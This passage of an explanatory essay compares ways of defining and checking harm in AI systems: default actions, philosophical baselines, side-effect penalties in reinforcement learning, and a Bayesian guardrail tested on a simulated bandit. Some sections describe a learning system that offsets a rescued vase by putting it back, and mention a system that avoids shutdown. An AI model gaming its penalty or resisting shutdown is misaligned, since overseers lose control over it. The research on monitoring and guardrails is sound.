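and then take the largest value over all such alternatives. The formula already had this form in the 2022 version. Richens and colleagues restate it with a bracket in a different place, as $\max\{0,\min(d,\,u(o')-u(o))\}$, which gives different results. Take a diner who has 30 dollars and leaves the customary 20 on a bill of 100. The original formula gives $\min(0.2,\,0.3)-0.2=0$, so the diner does no harm. The restated one gives $\min(0.2,\,0.1)=0.1$, so even the customary tip is harmful. This is probably a slip, because they use the original form when they work through an example of their own, and their objections don't depend on it.

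### Max harm in the treatment example

Richens and colleagues call this measure the max harm, and they object that it gives treatment 1 a harm above zero. Nobody who dies after treatment 1 would have lived untreated, but 16% of patients die on treatment 1 and would have lived on treatment 2. They argue that people usually describe the harms of a medicine by comparing it with a placebo, so a drug that works less well than another for some group of patients is called less effective for that group, and is called harmful only if it does worse than no treatment. They accept that max harm may suit a doctor who can see in advance what each patient needs, but they found taking the maximum over default actions "not desirable" in all the examples they explored.

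Beckers and colleagues defend the figure of 16%. Since effective treatments exist, they take being cured as the default, and they conclude that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. On this count, treatment 1 is still less harmful, as doctors believe.

However, the two treatments get different harm scores because of how causation is defined, not because more alternatives are compared. Of the 20% of patients who die of an allergic reaction to treatment 2, 16% would have lived on treatment 1 and the other 4% would have died whatever the doctor did. If we count only the deaths that another choice would have prevented, both treatments score 16%. The definition of causation adds the other 4% to treatment 2's score, because the treatment killed those patients before the disease could. It is reasonable to say that a drug harms the patients it kills, but a check that only compares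 outcomes would leave out this 4% and give both treatments the same score.

Beckers and colleagues also object to using no treatment as the default. A doctor who treats nobody would then harm nobody, so withholding treatment would be preferable to treatment 2. That follows if the doctor cares only about minimizing harm, but Richens and colleagues recommend taking an action's expected utility and subtracting its expected harm multiplied by a number $\lambda$, which represents aversion to harm. Treatment 2 scores $0.8-0.1\lambda$ and withholding treatment scores 0.5, so withholding scores higher only if $\lambda$ is above 3. The objection is stronger against a check based on harm alone, which does not count the lives that treatment 2 saves.

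Max harm can also be stricter than the any-default rule. The any-default rule compares the doctor's action with the same default for every patient, averages the harm over patients, and then takes the default that gives the highest average. Max harm picks the best alternative for each patient before averaging. Withholding treatment scores 0.40 under the any-default rule, because 40% of all patients would die untreated but survive with treatment 2. It scores 0.46 under max harm, because 46% would die untreated but survive with at least one of the treatments. No doctor could save all of these patients without knowing who is resistant and who is allergic. If both rules count only preventable deaths, they flag the same actions at zero tolerance, so the difference matters only if the check tolerates some harm.

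Giving each option a single score, based on comparing it with all the alternatives, avoids the circles that pairwise comparisons can produce. In the tuberculosis clinic that Sawant and Stensrud describe, two sensible pairwise comparisons led from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which leave most patients worse off than no treatment. An option's score could instead be the largest share of patients that it leaves worse off than any one alternative would. From their figures, this share is between one half and two thirds for no treatment and for strong antibiotics, and between two thirds and five sixths for weak antibiotics, so no option scores worse than weak antibiotics. But every option scores at least one half, so a check with a threshold below that flags all three.

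### Cases involving other people's choices

The other objections from Richens and colleagues involve third parties. In the first, a soldier is drowning and his officer could swim out to rescue him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot if he doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The soldier would have died either way, so it seems wrong to say that the officer harmed him. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire and suppose that the officer attempted the rescue, the second sharpshooter has no reason to fire and the soldier lives. The officer therefore harmed the soldier under the definition by Beckers and colleagues.

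This problem comes from holding facts fixed, and a check can compare an action with many defaults without doing that. If we compare staying on the bank with each of the officer's two options, the soldier dies in both and the harm is zero. The case is also an exception to the near-equivalence that Richens and colleagues describe, because the largest harm over default actions is zero even though all the conditions for strict harm hold.

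Beckers and colleagues discuss a simpler version. An officer decides whether to order two soldiers to shoot someone, but one of the soldiers is a spy who will do the opposite of what he orders, so the victim dies either way. They concede that blaming the officer for the death sounds much less plausible if he gives no order. But they regard this as an unsolved problem for theories of causation in general and set it aside.

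The second objection adds a robber to the story of the golf clubs. Alice decides not to give Bob her clubs, unaware that Eve plans to rob him and that Eve wouldn't dare if he were holding a club. Eve robs Bob. For the robbery to count as harm, the default utility must be higher than Bob's utility after the robbery. But then Alice harmed Bob too, because he ended up below the default and her gift would have prevented that. Richens and colleagues think that Alice merely failed to benefit Bob. Their definition gives that result if her default action is to keep the clubs.

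Unlike the drowning soldier example, this case counts against comparing with every alternative. Alice and Eve both contributed to the same outcome for Bob, so a single default utility for him can't distinguish between them. Judging each of them against her own default action can.

Beckers and colleagues accept that Alice harmed Bob and deny that this is a problem. In their view, leaving someone without golf clubs is quite different from causing him to be robbed, and harming Bob doesn't necessarily make Alice blameworthy. They use "harm" as a morally neutral word, since forest fires harm people too. They suspect their critics are relying on intuitions about blame.

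They respond in the same way to a third case, in which Alice steals money from Bob and Eve, out of pity, gives him the same amount. Bob ends up with what he started with, so if that is the default, the theft did no harm. To make the harm equal to the amount stolen, the default would have to exceed what Bob started with by at least that amount, so it would depend on how much Alice stole. Richens and colleagues think the theft was harmful whether or not somebody reimbursed Bob. Beckers and colleagues think this makes sense only if "harmful" means something close to "blameworthy".

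For an automated check, what gets flagged matters more than what the word "harm" means. A check that uses a default utility may flag a system for failing to prevent a loss that nobody expected it to prevent, and may pass a system that takes money without permission if someone else is going to replace the money. A check that uses default actions can pass the first system and flag the second, but only if whoever lists the defaults has thought about what the system is supposed to do.

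### What makes something a default

Beckers and colleagues think that default actions have a deeper problem. Suppose a doctor prescribes a standard and very reliable medication, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. The doctor clearly harmed the patient, even if nobody would blame the doctor. But prescribing the medication is also the obvious default action, so comparing what the doctor did with the default shows no harm.

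Richens and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a doctor follows the guidelines and gives treatment 2 to a patient who turns out to be allergic. They argue that the question of whether the treatment harmed this patient is about the effect of the treatment itself, whatever the guidelines required, so the right default is no treatment. Beckers and colleagues reply that a default has little purpose if any action can serve as one, and that their critics offer no systematic way to tell which actions qualify.

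That is a good objection, and it also applies to candidate sets. If every available action is a candidate, the any-default rule flags an action whenever something better was possible, and the every-default rule flags nothing. H2 also covers every alternative in the model, and the definition by Beckers and colleagues stays selective only because of H1. If we set the default utility to 1, the utility of the best possible outcome, H1 excludes only perfect outcomes, and keeping the golf clubs counts as harmful again.

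Considering every alternative can also take too much computation. Richens and colleagues note that even their simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of actions, which no program can check one by one. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an event harmed someone is intractable in general, with running time likely to grow exponentially with the number of variables. They expect this to matter little in practice because many models have few variables. The problem also becomes much easier if we stop looking for facts to hold fixed, since the running time then depends only on the number of possible actions. Using a short list of default actions avoids most of this computation, but someone has to choose the list.

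### Several default utilities are equivalent to one

Neither group states the following result, but it follows from the fact that only H1 depends on the default. Suppose that people agree on the causal model and on the utilities but propose different default utilities. An action that fails H2 is harmless under every candidate. An action that meets H2 is harmful under exactly those candidates that are higher than the utility of the outcome, and the same goes for strict harm if H3 holds too. Each rule for combining verdicts then needs only one of the candidates:

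- The any-default rule gives the same verdicts as the highest candidate alone.
- The every-default rule gives the same verdicts as the lowest candidate alone.
- A weighted vote gives the same verdicts as a quantile. To find it, start with the highest candidate and add up the weights on the way down until the total exceeds the share $s$ that the vote requires. The candidate at which this happens can replace the whole set.

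Suppose, for example, that a diner has a 100-dollar bill to settle and 30 dollars in cash, and people disagree about whether the custom is to tip 0%, 15% or 20%. As before, each dollar is worth 0.01 to the waiter. The table shows the harm under each candidate custom and whether each rule flags the tip at zero tolerance, with equal weights for the vote.

| Tip | Harm if the custom is 0% | Harm if 15% | Harm if 20% | Any-default | Majority vote | Every-default |
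|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dollars | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Flag | Flag | Pass |
| 10 dollars | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Flag | Flag | Pass |
| 16 dollars | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| 20 dollars | 0 | 0 | 0 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The any-default rule flags every tip below 20 dollars, just as a single default of 20% would, and the vote flags every tip below 15 dollars. One default of 0% is enough to stop the every-default rule from flagging anything, because no tip can be lower.

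The same holds for amounts of harm. In the formula from *Quantifying Harm*, raising $d$ never reduces the harm, so the highest candidate gives the largest harm and the lowest gives the smallest. Averaging over uncertain circumstances preserves this order, so the result also holds for expected harm and for any tolerance. Sometimes different candidates give the same harm. The diner with only 5 dollars does the same harm by leaving 1 dollar whether the custom is 15% or 20%, because the waiter could not have received more than 5.

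The weighted average is an exception, because no single default gives the same harm for every tip. With equal weights, the average harm is about 0.117 for no tip, 0.05 for a $10 tip and 0.013 for a $16 tip. A single default would have to be 11.7% to give the first figure, 15% for the second and 17.3% for the third.

Beckers and colleagues use a default interval to separate harm from benefit, and outcomes inside it count as neither. If we treat every point in the interval as a candidate default, this is the every-default rule, applied once to harm and once to benefit.

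The any-default rule is simple to apply but easy to distort. People can ignore disagreements about the lower candidates, so they have less to specify. But if one person persuades the others to include a custom of 50%, that candidate alone determines every verdict. A vote is less sensitive to a single extreme proposal. None of this works if people also disagree about utilities, because the same outcome may be above the default on one person's scale and below it on another's.

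### Why default actions are different

A default action sets a separate comparison level for each person, unlike a default utility, which is the same number for everyone. If the default is treatment 1, for example, the level is 1 for patients who would survive on it and 0 for those who would not. Two default actions can be ranked in the same way as two default utilities only if one leaves every patient at least as well off as the other.

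Treatment 1 and no treatment can be ranked like this, because nobody who would live untreated dies on treatment 1. If these are the only two candidate defaults, the any-default rule gives the same verdicts as using treatment 1 as the sole default, and the every-default rule gives the same verdicts as using no treatment.

Treatment 2 doesn't fit into this ranking. Of all patients, it saves 40% who would die untreated but kills 10% who would live. Compared with treatment 1, it saves 16% and loses a different 16%. The most demanding default therefore depends on which action the doctor proposes. For treatment 2 it is treatment 1, and for the other two options it is treatment 2. None of the three can replace the whole set, because the any-default rule at zero tolerance flags all three options and no default flags itself. Beckers and colleagues also allow default utilities that vary with the circumstances.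 These can cause the same difficulty when the circumstances are uncertain, because one candidate may be higher than another in some circumstances and lower in others.

We could still define a single default as the best outcome each patient would get from any of the three options. But measuring harm against this default gives the max harm again, except for the 4% of patients whom treatment 2 kills and nothing could have saved. Withholding treatment has a harm of 0.46 against this default, compared with 0.40 under the any-default rule, because this default compares the doctor with someone who already knows how every patient will respond.

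## Where candidate defaults come from

The examples so far came with their candidate defaults already listed, but anyone building a harm check has to write the list. The entries usually come from five sources: the state of affairs beforehand, doing nothing, standard practice, what the affected person is entitled to, and the best action available. Moral philosophers call a default a baseline, and they disagree about which one is right. Petersen (2020), in *Harm and Criminalization*, suggests that few of them addressed the question because the most obvious harms count as harms on almost any baseline. That is reassuring for a check that uses several defaults, but in some quite ordinary cases different defaults give different answers.

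### The state of affairs beforehand

If the default is how things stood before the action, an action harms someone who is worse off after it than before. In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman grants that this default has one clear advantage, which is that it requires no guess about what would otherwise have happened. But, as Richens and colleagues objected, it attributes to the action changes that were already under way. In Immerman's example, a treatment slows a worsening disease. The patient still ends up worse off than before, so this default counts the treatment as harmful even though it helped. Medical researchers avoid this mistake by comparing treated patients with untreated ones, and Immerman concludes that a good default holds outside factors constant in the same way.

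One repair is to count only the losses that the action itself caused. The disease caused the patient's decline, so the treatment doesn't count as harmful. But if you push a pedestrian out of the path of a car and she falls and skins her knee, the push caused an injury she didn't have a moment earlier, so the rescue counts as harmful under this version.

Petersen mentions another gap, using a case from the philosophers Kahane and Savulescu. A child born blind and deaf has never been better off, so a comparison with the past shows no harm, even if the parents deliberately caused the condition during the pregnancy. A comparison with the normal human condition would show the harm, but that default has trouble with two of Petersen's test cases, a theft and a meteor strike. A rich person whose car is stolen can still live better than most people, and a meteor that injured everyone would also lower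 the norm against which its victims are compared.

Some papers still defend using the past as the default. Unruh (2022) argues in *A Hybrid Account of Harm* that the past is a more plausible default than what would otherwise have happened, and *What it means for an event to harm* combines a historical baseline with a causal account of harming.

### Doing nothing

Immerman proposes that an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them. The most popular rival proposal compares the action with whatever the agent would have done instead. The philosopher Alastair Norcross argues against that rival with an imagined case. The basketball coach Bobby Knight, famous for his temper, chokes someone who has annoyed him, but would have done something much worse without his anger-management classes. Compared with that default, the choking benefits the victim.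 *Some Acts Really Harm* (Eggleston, 2025) restates Norcross's general point that the more malevolent the agent is, the more lenient this default becomes. What an AI system would have done instead is therefore a poor candidate, especially under the every-default rule, where one lenient default is enough to clear an action.

Norcross also rejects doing nothing as the default. In his example, a scientist is about to torture a victim by machine but hands the controls to a visitor. If she presses nothing, the victim suffers the maximum pain. Button 99 reduces the pain slightly, button 98 a little more, and so on down to button 0, which prevents it entirely. She presses 99. Compared with doing nothing, she has helped the victim. Norcross finds that conclusion unacceptable because she could have pressed 0.

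Eggleston accepts that the visitor helped. He reverses the case, so that someone is about to enjoy the maximum pleasure and button 99 takes a little of it away. Pressing 99 then seems to do a small harm, even though the visitor could have taken away all the pleasure, so the existence of a far more extreme option doesn't settle whether an act helps or harms. He also adds eleven buttons to the original machine, most of which increase the pain. Pressing 99 now looks even more like a benefit, and it would be odd if buttons that nobody pressed had changed whether it helped or harmed. Eggleston thinks the visitor deserves severe criticism even though she helped.

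A check that decides which actions go ahead has no separate verdict for actions that help but deserve severe criticism. It allows button 99 if doing nothing is its only default, but treats button 99 as contested if "press 0" is also a candidate. That verdict seems fair, since philosophers disagree about the case.

Neglect raises the same difficulty, because doing nothing can never count as harmful when the default is also doing nothing. Immerman accepts that neglecting a dog is very wrong without being a harm. That may work in ethics, which has other ways to condemn neglect, but a harm check would need another default to catch it.

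Norcross also distinguishes two meanings of "doing nothing", since the agent could be present but inactive or absent altogether. The difference doesn't matter in the buttons example, but it does when software is driving a car. If the software becomes inactive, nobody is steering, whereas a person would probably be driving if the software had never been there.

### Standard practice, entitlements and the best action

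Standard practice is a practical default because it is often written down, as in clinical guidelines. It also lets some omissions count as harmful, such as a doctor's failure to treat. But using it as a default assumes that the practice is good. This can hide harm done by the practice itself, as in Beckers and colleagues' example of a rare allergic reaction. The default also shifts whenever the practice changes, as in the tuberculosis clinic example.

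What a person is entitled to depends on what others owe them. Immerman discusses using the moral minimum as the default, where the agent meets every obligation and does nothing more. A neglected dog is worse off than it would be with an owner who did the minimum, so the neglect is harmful. But suppose a strange dog is about to attack a toddler, and the toddler's parent can stop it only by throwing a rock, which injures the dog. Because the parent was obliged to throw the rock, the throw doesn't count as harmful under this default, although it plainly harmed the dog. A check that used only this default would miss any injury a system causes while doing its duty.

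Basing defaults on entitlements also requires moral theory. Petersen raises this as a general objection to the harm principle, which ties criminalization to the prevention of harm. The principle's defenders use moral theory to decide which harms count, and Petersen argues that they could then use moral theory alone to decide what to criminalize. A harm check faces a similar objection if its designers need a complete moral theory to list the entitlements.

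The best available action is the strictest default that the agent could have met. Norcross's verdict on button 99 relies on it, and it is reasonable there because the visitor would have lost nothing by pressing 0. In other cases it is too demanding. Judged against it, someone who hesitates between giving 5% and 6% of their salary to charity, and gives 5%, harms the recipients. If the outcomes are certain and the action affects only one person, adding this default makes every other available action redundant as a default under the any-default rule, because none would leave that person better off. The situation before the action can still be a stricter default, as it is for a patient who will decline whatever the doctor does.

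Norcross concludes that no default is right in every case. He argues that an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than "the appropriate alternative" would have, and that the conversation helps determine which alternative is appropriate. He imagines that his father leaves him half of an estate. Without a will he would have inherited all of it, but he has been a bad son and deserves nothing. The claim that the will harmed him may be true in a conversation about his plans for the whole estate, while the claim that it benefited him may be true in one about how he treated his father.

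Eggleston objects that someone could know everything about an act and its effects and still be unable to say whether it was harmful, because they lack information about the conversation. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, finds it difficult to specify the appropriate alternative and prefers to state the contrast explicitly. Norcross replies in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* that their positions are quite close. An automated check usually has no conversation to rely on, so explicit contrasts suit it better. Norcross also holds that the basic facts are comparative, such as that an act was worse for someone than one alternative and better than another. A check that reports a separate verdict for each default states facts of this kind.

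### Three defaults from research on side effects

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, came to the problem from a practical direction. A designer who rewards a robot for crossing a room may forget to penalize it for breaking a vase on the way. Instead of listing everything that the robot should leave alone, researchers added a general penalty for changing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the system this total reward at each step:

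$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $s'$ is the default state of the world, $d$ measures how far the actual state departs from $s'$, and $\beta$ sets how much that departure matters. Most of the work on choosing $s'$ dates from 2017 to 2023, and it produced three main candidates.

The simplest default is the starting state, $s'_t=s_0$. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The system can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it touches the dish. It takes the dish off the belt because the starting state can't be restored once the customer has eaten the sushi. A penalty with this default gives the system a reason to prevent natural changes and interfere with what other people do.

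The inaction default, $s'_t=s_t^{(0)}$, is the state the world would be in at time $t$ if the system had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the system leaves the dish alone. This default causes trouble when the task is to prevent something. In another test, a vase is moving towards the end of a belt, where it will break, and the system earns a reward for taking it off. Since the vase breaks in the default world, an intact vase counts as a departure from the default at every step after the rescue. The system therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting.

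*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction default, $s'_t=s_t^{(t-1)}$, so that a system that rescues a vase has no reason to undo the rescue to get back to the default. This default is the state the world would be in if the system had done everything it did up to the previous step and then nothing for one step. The rescue counts as a departure only at the step when it happens. From the next step on, the default includes the rescued vase, so putting the vase back gains nothing.

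A one-step comparison misses delayed effects. If the system puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the default also contains a vase on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues therefore run both worlds forward, with no further action from the system, and compare the results. This look-ahead causes a new problem. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of a system that has to open the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The system receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it.

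Closing the door is also offsetting, but it is useful. Lindner and colleagues distinguish undoing a step towards the task, such as opening the door, from undoing the task's result, such as the rescue of the vase. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest comparing a whole plan with inaction over a short period. The system could then close the door but would have no reason to reverse changes from long ago, which people may now rely on.

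A more serious fault of stepwise inaction is that it never penalizes doing nothing, even when doing nothing is disastrous. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, point out that a system driving a car might treat letting go of the wheel as the least disruptive option. Lindner and colleagues add that the older inaction default fails in the same way if the system takes over a car that is already moving.

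Turner and colleagues explain what using each default assumes about how the world is arranged for the designer's purposes. Using the starting state assumes that things are already well arranged. Using inaction assumes that the processes under way at the start will arrange them well. Using stepwise inaction assumes that other agents, such as people, keep adjusting the world in response to what the system does. None of these assumptions suits a moving car, which the system itself must steer continuously.

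The default may also be uncertain. SafeLife is a set of simulated worlds in which small patterns grow and die, sometimes at random. To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley sample 1,000 states from a run without the system and 1,000 from a run with it, and compare how often each kind of cell appears in each place. Even two runs without the system differ by about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells, so a check with zero tolerance would flag a departure from the default even when the system did nothing.

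More recent work still uses stepwise inaction. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a test based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The system has to reach a goal, and smashing a vat counts as a side effect. In one layout, a vat with a person trapped inside stands in the way. Without any penalty, the system smashed the vat as a shortcut, freeing the person 98.7% of the time. With only the side-effect penalty, the rate fell to 0.3%. It rose to 99.8% when the researchers also rewarded improvements in the trapped person's situation. This reward still uses inaction as the default, but it counts gains as well as losses.

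### Whether the errors cancel

Suppose a check uses all three defaults with the any-default rule. It counts only losses to people, has a tolerance of zero, and uses Krakovna and colleagues' method of looking ahead.

| What the system does | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction | Any-default rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the sushi away from the hungry customer | Pass | Flag | Flag | Flag |
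| Takes the vase off the belt | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Puts the rescued vase back | Flag | Pass | Flag | Flag |
| Takes over a moving car and never steers, so that it crashes | Flag | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| Gives a declining patient a drug that slows the decline | Flag | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| Leaves a child trapped in a vat | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Judging an action harmful if it fails against any default gives the right result in the first four rows, because each harmful action fails against at least one default and rescuing the vase fails against none. The every-default rule would pass all six actions, including the crash.

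The check wrongly flags giving the drug because it uses the starting state as a default. That default would also flag withholding the drug, since the patient declines either way. But without it the check would miss the crash, which neither version of inaction catches. Replacing the starting state with standard practice works better in these cases. A competent driver steers, so the check still flags the crash, and it allows the drug if that is the usual treatment. It also flags leaving the child in the vat, provided that people in the system's position normally attempt a rescue. None of the original three defaults can do that when the check counts only losses, because the child is already trapped at the start and stays trapped if the system does nothing. But to specify standard practice, designers need to know something about driving, medicine and rescue, while the original three defaults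 are defined the same way in every domain.

The errors accumulate if the check counts every departure from a default, including improvements. The vase is intact in the starting state and broken under inaction. Whatever the system does, the vase ends up either intact or broken, so it differs from one of the two defaults and the any-default rule flags every option. The same happens with anything that differs between the two defaults. Turner and colleagues penalize both increases and decreases, but in the system's own ability to achieve various goals. They do this because a system that avoids shutdown gains abilities compared with one that accepts it, and a penalty on losses alone would miss that gain.

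### Disagreements about what was possible

The self-driving car that Beckers and colleagues describe shows a limit of every candidate set. The car will hit the stationary car within 8 seconds. The manufacturer assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to react to an alert, so it has given the software only two options in such situations: do nothing or steer into the fence. Bob claims that alerting him was a third option. As before, the collision has a utility of 0 for Bob, hitting the fence 0.5 and escaping without injury 1.

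No range of defaults within the manufacturer's model can represent this dispute. If the candidates are the two available actions, steering does no harm compared with either doing nothing or itself, so it is robustly harmless. If the candidates are default utilities, condition H3 fails under all of them because doing nothing would have been worse, so steering is never strictly harmful. In Bob's model, steering does harm of 0.5 compared with alerting him, and it is strictly harmful under every default utility above 0.5. Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle who is right, and they don't expect a unique correct model. They know of no discussion of how to choose reasonable default values, although guidance exists for choosing the variables of a causal model.

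A check can represent the dispute if each candidate pairs a model of what could have happened with a default within that model. Let $q$ be the probability that Bob would have escaped unhurt after an alert, and suppose he would otherwise have hit the stationary car. The expected harm of steering compared with alerting him is $0.5q$, and the expected harm of alerting him compared with steering is $0.5(1-q)$. The manufacturer's 10-second assumption amounts to setting $q$ to zero. If $q$ is 0.2, the expected harm is 0.1 for steering and 0.4 for alerting, so a check with a tolerance of 0.2 allows the car to steer into the fence but flags the alert.

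With zero tolerance, the any-default rule flags steering whenever $q$ is above zero, however small. Anyone can then produce a flag by thinking of another alternative with some chance of a better result. Measuring drivers' reaction times would help estimate $q$, but it would not settle what Bob was entitled to expect from the car.

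## Using evidence to decide which candidates count: the Bayesian guardrail

Measuring drivers' reaction times can rule out some models of the self-driving car. A check could use evidence this way on all its candidates, dropping the implausible ones and applying the any-default rule to the rest. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops the most detailed scheme of this kind, a program called a guardrail that vets an AI system's actions before they go ahead. The guardrail rejects an action if its probability of harm is too high under any sufficiently plausible candidate.

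Their candidates, though, are theories of how the world works, not defaults. They treat harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, and leave its definition open so that users can adopt the one by Richens and colleagues, the one by Beckers and colleagues, or another. Someone therefore has to choose the default before the guardrail runs, for example by defining harm as "the patient died and would have lived on treatment 1".

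### The most worried member of a committee

Bengio and colleagues introduce the idea by imagining a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory of the world. All the theories fit the data equally well, and one is correct, but nobody knows which. When someone proposes an action, each member estimates the probability that it will lead to harm.

Averaging the estimates weights every member equally, so the average can be wrong if the member with the correct theory is in the minority. Suppose nine members put the risk at 1% and the tenth puts it at 60%. The average is 6.9%, so if the tenth member is right, the true risk is almost nine times the average. The highest estimate can't be too low, because it is at least as high as the correct member's estimate.

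But this lets a member with an outlandish theory veto anything, so the guardrail also depends on how plausible each theory is. In Bayesian statistics, each theory starts with a prior probability. After each observation, we multiply the theory's probability by the probability it gave to that observation, then rescale the theories' probabilities so they add up to 1. The result is the theory's posterior probability.

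If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the true theory eventually has a higher posterior than any other. The guardrail can then multiply each theory's posterior by its harm estimate, find the theory with the largest product, and use that theory's harm estimate. If a false theory has the largest product despite its lower posterior, its harm estimate must be higher than the true theory's. This works only after enough observations, and the result doesn't specify how many. An AI's actions also affect what it observes, so its observations are rarely independent draws.

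### How α selects the plausible theories

The second method allows for observations that depend on earlier ones. List the theories from most to least probable, with posteriors $p_1\ge p_2\ge p_3$ and so on. For a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the $n$-th theory is plausible enough to count if

$$p_n\ge\alpha\,(p_1+p_2+\dots+p_n).$$

Suppose four theories have posteriors of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the risk of some action under them is 1%, 2%, 5% and 40%, respectively. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, only the first two theories count, since the third has 16% of the combined weight of the first three, and the guardrail's risk estimate is 2%. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the third theory also counts and the estimate is 5%. If $\alpha$ is 0.04, all four count and the estimate is 40%. The average weighted by the posteriors is 3.9%.

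Let $S_\alpha$ be the set of theories that count, $\tau^*$ the true theory, $P(\tau^*)$ its prior, and $\delta$ the chance of failure that we are willing to accept. The main result, Proposition 4.5, is that if $\alpha<\delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\tau^*,D,x)\;\le\;\max_{\tau\in S_\alpha}P(\text{harm}\mid\tau,D,x)$$

at every time step and for every $x$, where $D$ is the data so far and $x$ is the situation together with the proposed action. The promise covers the whole run, so the chance of failure doesn't build up from step to step.

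The proof depends on how far the true theory's posterior can fall through bad luck. Bengio and colleagues compare the reciprocal of this posterior to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. If such a stock costs 1 today, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Otherwise you could buy it, wait for it to reach 20, and expect a profit. Likewise, the chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls to a twentieth of its prior is at most 5%. So if $\alpha$ is less than a twentieth of the prior, the true theory has at least a 95% chance of staying in the set. As long as it is in the set, the highest estimate can't be below the true theory's.

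### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine, called a bandit, with 10 arms. The agent pulls one arm at each step. It can see which of ten possible features each arm has, but it doesn't know which features pay. A reward vector specifies which features pay, and all $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible vectors are equally likely at the start. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that pay, and the actual reward varies around this average with a standard deviation of 1.

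The machine explodes if a reward exceeds a fixed threshold, which is the average reward one can expect from the best arm. An explosion counts as a death and ends the episode, which can last up to 25 steps. If an arm's average reward equals the threshold, half of all pulls on it cause an explosion. The agent prefers arms it expects to give high rewards, so its goal conflicts with safety, much as a company's pursuit of profit can.

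The experiment compared four guardrails at several tolerances, with 10,000 episodes for each setting. The first uses the true reward vector, which the others don't have. The second averages the harm estimates of all the vectors, weighted by their posteriors, which corresponds to the weighted rule. The third uses the highest harm estimate among the vectors that $\alpha$ selects. The fourth uses the harm estimate of the vector with the largest product of posterior and harm estimate, even though the observations here are not independent draws. If a guardrail rejects all ten arms, the episode ends.

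| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True vector | Near zero at low tolerances, high at 0.1 | Generally higher than with the average |
| Weighted average | Zero at low tolerances, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than with the true vector |
| Highest estimate, $\alpha$ near 1 | Frequent, because it rarely rejects anything | Higher, until early deaths start to reduce it |
| Highest estimate, middling $\alpha$ | Similar to the average, sometimes more and sometimes fewer | Similar to the average |
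| Highest estimate, $\alpha$ near 0 | Few | Low, because it rejects almost every action |
| Largest product | Few | Low |

With 1,024 equally likely vectors, the true one has a prior of 1/1,024. A 95% guarantee means setting $\delta$ to 0.05, which requires $\alpha$ to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The experiment used values from close to 0 to close to 1, and a value near 1 is about 20,000 times too large for that guarantee. When $\alpha$ is 1/1,024 (about 0.001) or more, the guaranteed success rate is zero or negative, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge can happen. A middling $\alpha$ may work reasonably well in this game, but the theorem doesn't explain why, because it applies only when $\alpha$ is so small that the guardrail rejects almost everything.

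The first step shows why. No vector has lost any weight yet, so at an $\alpha$ of 0.00005 all 1,024 are in the set. The highest harm estimate for an arm comes from a vector in which all of the arm's features add to the reward. The explosion threshold is about 4.1, so an arm with three such features has a 13% chance of exploding. At a tolerance of 0.1, the guardrail therefore allows only arms with at most two features, which is about 5% of arms. In 57% of episodes no arm qualifies, and the episode ends before the first pull. The weighted average would allow about 38% of arms on the first step, and the true vector about 53%.

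All the posteriors are equal on the first step, so the largest product comes from the highest harm estimate. The guardrail based on the largest product therefore makes the same choices on that step, which probably explains much of its caution.

The cautious guardrail also learns slowly. At an $\alpha$ of 0.00005, a vector leaves the set only after evidence cuts its weight below about a twentieth of its starting value. The agent can learn only from the arms it may pull, which have few features. The evidence it gets about those features also applies to any other arms that share them, but it gets none about features that the permitted arms lack. Arms with several untested features therefore still look dangerous.

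A low estimate at each step doesn't guarantee a safe episode, even if the estimate is correct. An agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of dying, which is why the agent often dies even with the cheating guardrail at a tolerance of 0.1. To keep the risk for the whole episode at 5%, the risk at each step would have to be about 0.2%.

In a further test, the agent pulled arms at random for 10,000 episodes, with no rejections and no deaths. At large values of $\alpha$, the guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. This high success rate came from less dangerous arms, and for arms with a true risk of 50% the estimate was usually too low. This is a reason to examine a guardrail's errors on the most dangerous actions separately when testing it.

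### When no candidate is true

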